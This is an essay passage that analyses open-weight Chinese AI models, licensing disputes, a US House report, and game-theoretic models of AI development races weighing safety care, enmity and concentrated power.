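### Why chip and cloud companies like free models

Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all signed the July letter, as Scott also notes. The obvious criticism is that they want openness in a part of the market where they don't need to make money. Bostrom explained in 2016 why this can be good business. A mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can let its rivals copy the method and still profit, because it owns ore that the method makes valuable.

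Suppose a customer has $100 to spend on AI and pays $60 for a closed model and $40 for the computing to run it. If an equally good model is free, the customer can spend the whole $100 on computing, two and a half times as much. Nvidia would gain less than this suggests, because the closed developer would have spent much of its $60 on chips anyway. Google could gain sales of cloud computing but lose sales of its closed models.

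Closed developers have the opposite motive. Forkast argues that they are defending prices that cheap Chinese models are pushing down. Both sides have a financial interest, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. A customer who can leave a bad supplier is better off even if Nvidia profits from the move.

### Free to download, less free to sell

Moonshot also wants to profit from K3. The licence for its predecessor, K2, allowed almost any use but required very large companies to display the model's name. K3's licence is stricter. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes a clause requiring companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months.

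Interconnected calls this limit "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Companies that run K3 only for themselves still pay nothing. The Next Web reports that Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from the model. At 30 percent, a cloud company charging K3's price of $15 per million output tokens would pay Moonshot $4.50 of it. Publishing the weights gave customers a choice of supplier, with seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter at release, but most of them charged the same as Moonshot.

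The licence also makes the model easier for the US government to control. An American court might treat a downloaded file as information that the government can't forbid people to receive, but a contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which sanctions could prohibit.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They wanted to know, among other things, whether those companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

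Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing a model built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models. These details come from *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), by the news agency IANS.

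The chairmen compare this with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes Chinese developers who operate at a loss with state support, then tighten their licences once customers depend on them. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American programme for open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

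I think the comparison with Huawei is only half right. A network operator needs parts and updates from the company that made its equipment, whereas DoorDash's copies will keep working whatever Beijing decides. But Airbnb has no right to the next Qwen, and a model that is good today may be poor in a year. Beijing may never use this leverage. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected since January 2025 that the Chinese government would close off such models, yet the releases have continued.

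American customers gained an alternative that the chairmen admit no American developer matches on price and performance. But much of the power moved from a few American companies to a few Chinese ones. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter in which Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) warns that an open model can also bring in its exporter's chips, cloud services and standards. Huawei, for instance, markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

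### A race in which caution costs speed

Competition normally gives customers lower prices and better products. It may also make developers less careful, which could outweigh those benefits if a single careless developer can cause a disaster for everybody.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem with a model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong summarised online in *AI arms race*. A 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the model's rules and extends it.

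1. Each team has some capability, *x*.
2. Each team chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows it down, so its performance is *x* − *s*.
3. The team with the best performance wins and builds the AI.
4. The AI is safe with probability *s*, using the winner's level of care. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. After a disaster everyone gets 0.

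The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.8, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.5. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster is about 50 percent.

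The leader does better by lowering its care to 0.6. To overtake now, the follower would have to go below 0.3, and could expect slightly less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it stays behind. The leader wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster. More generally, the follower stays behind as long as *s* − lead is no more than (1 − *e*) × *s*, so the most care a leader can take without losing its place is

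care = lead / *e*

with a maximum of 1. If an open release helps the follower cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader can afford a care level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. Neither team has become more reckless by nature.

More teams raise the danger because the best two are usually closer together in capability. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the second is 1/3 with two teams and 1/11 with ten.

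Information can also raise the danger. When none of *n* teams knows any capability, including its own, each starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting care by a small amount *d* raises that chance by about *d*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. But the cut also makes the team's own AI less safe, which costs it *d*/*n* on average. The two balance at *s* = 1/(*n* × *e*), again with a maximum of 1. Once the teams know their capabilities, two that are almost level also know that the smallest cut will decide the race. With enmity still at 0.5, the model gives these averages:

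| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

One reader of Armstrong's summary concluded that people should "hope for a monopoly on AI". Another objected that a real company doesn't choose its level of care once and keep it, and might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe the work was dangerous. Nobody can measure capability or care on the model's scales, so its percentages are not forecasts, but the model is useful for finding out which changes make a race safer or more dangerous.

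One such change, a fall in enmity, favours openness. The leader's care depends on enmity as well as the lead, and enmity falls if the losers expect to share in what the winner builds. Suppose an open release shrinks the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 but halves enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can then raise its care from 0.6 to 0.8. Openness makes this race safer whenever it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. However, publishing last year's model gives rivals little reason to expect a share in superintelligence.

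The same formula implies that fear of concentrated power is itself dangerous. A team that expects tyranny if its rival wins has an enmity close to 1, so it will accept a high risk of disaster to avoid losing.

### When rivals can see each other

Emery and colleagues found that the result about information depends heavily on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their version, the better team is only more likely to win, and a number they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. In a common formula for this, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 10, and almost 100 percent when it is 100.

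At high decisiveness, races were more dangerous when everyone knew all the teams' capabilities than when each team knew only its own, as in the original model. At moderate decisiveness, public knowledge was often safer, because teams that learned they were far apart stopped cutting corners, and only closely matched teams kept racing.

Their other change was to let the losers cause a disaster too. For plausible settings, the danger rose as more of it depended on the losers, because trailing teams take less care and each team is tempted to leave caution to the others. This version seems closer to open models than the original does, since a developer in fifth place can still publish something dangerous.

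Open release gives rivals unusually good information about a developer's capabilities, because anyone can test an open model, while a closed developer can keep its best work hidden. In both versions of the theoretical model, learning that a rival is close reduces caution more than any other news, and American companies got that news from K3.

### When a leader can't afford to wait

One of Bostrom's worries about a narrower gap between the leaders was that a developer might no longer be able to win while using any safety method that takes time or weakens the system. If making an AI safe takes four months, a company eight months ahead can do the work and still finish first, but a company two months ahead can't, however responsible its managers are.

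But a company's lead is its distance from the nearest rival. If another closed company is two months behind, an open model four months behind doesn't shorten the lead. Open developers would matter much more if the closed companies paused together.

### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

Supporters of openness can accept all of this and still object that the race model leaves out the danger of concentrated power. In the model, a safe AI is good for the winner and at least tolerable for everyone else, whoever wins. Chatham House published a reply to the case for closed models that calls concentration of power "a fundamental AI risk" and says that only wider access to the technology and wider control over it can reduce that risk. A company or government with the only very powerful AI might rule permanently, and an AI that obeyed it perfectly would make this worse.

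Suppose, to use invented numbers, that open release cuts the chance that a small group seizes lasting power from 20 percent to 15, but raises the chance of an AI disaster from 5 percent to 8. If the two outcomes are equally bad, open release is the better choice, because the sum of the two risks falls from 25 to 23. If a seizure of power is only half as bad as the disaster, perhaps because people might eventually overthrow the group, the weighted sum rises from 15 to 15.5 and open release is the worse choice. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about open release because they differ on how bad each outcome would be.

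I think the reply is right to treat concentrated power as a danger comparable to the others. The word "only" is harder to defend. Competition authorities can break up companies or force them to serve their rivals, and governments can regulate AI without owning it. Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A company could allow that without publishing any weights. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, likewise reject a choice between a few dominant companies and powerful open models with too little oversight. These alternatives need a government able and willing to act, so they will not reassure people who distrust governments as much as companies.

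### How close an open model has to be

The claim that open models only follow closed ones weakens the claim that they prevent monopoly, because a model far behind the frontier is a weak check on whoever leads. Huang wrote in July that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* likewise argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default.

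Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, argues that open models don't have to beat the best closed ones, because a customer with "a credible right to exit" limits what a supplier can charge or demand. This is convincing for ordinary business. A model six months behind can answer Airbnb's guests well enough, and Airbnb can use it to bargain with OpenAI or Anthropic.

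The argument that open release prevents monopoly is much less convincing for the power that people fear most. If one company has an AI that can run its own research or break into any network, a model that was the best in the world six months ago may not be able to counter it. Checking that kind of power requires someone to keep publishing models close to the frontier as it moves. A congressional advisory body found that China's open ecosystem already lets it "innovate close to the frontier" despite its shortage of chips, according to The News. Open models that close to the frontier are good for competition, but they also leave every leader with less time to spare.

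The two claims are therefore compatible if "monopoly" means high prices and dependence on one supplier. But if it means decisive power over everyone else, an open model close enough to the leading model to prevent monopoly is also close enough to tighten the race.

### What the argument does for each hazard

Preventing monopoly is a benefit that could outweigh the harm from criminals and terrorists, but it doesn't make their attacks less likely to succeed. Having a spare model during an emergency, as Hugging Face did, can reduce that harm, but it belongs to the argument about defenders. Wider access could protect people more directly against misuse by a company or government that controls the best AI, provided that the open models are strong enough and people have the chips to run them.

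Preventing monopoly through open release usually makes acceleration worse. The open models that do most to prevent a dangerous monopoly also leave the leaders with the smallest lead and the least time for safety. Open release could ease acceleration if it made developers much less afraid of losing to one another, but American and Chinese officials' responses to K3 show little sign of that.
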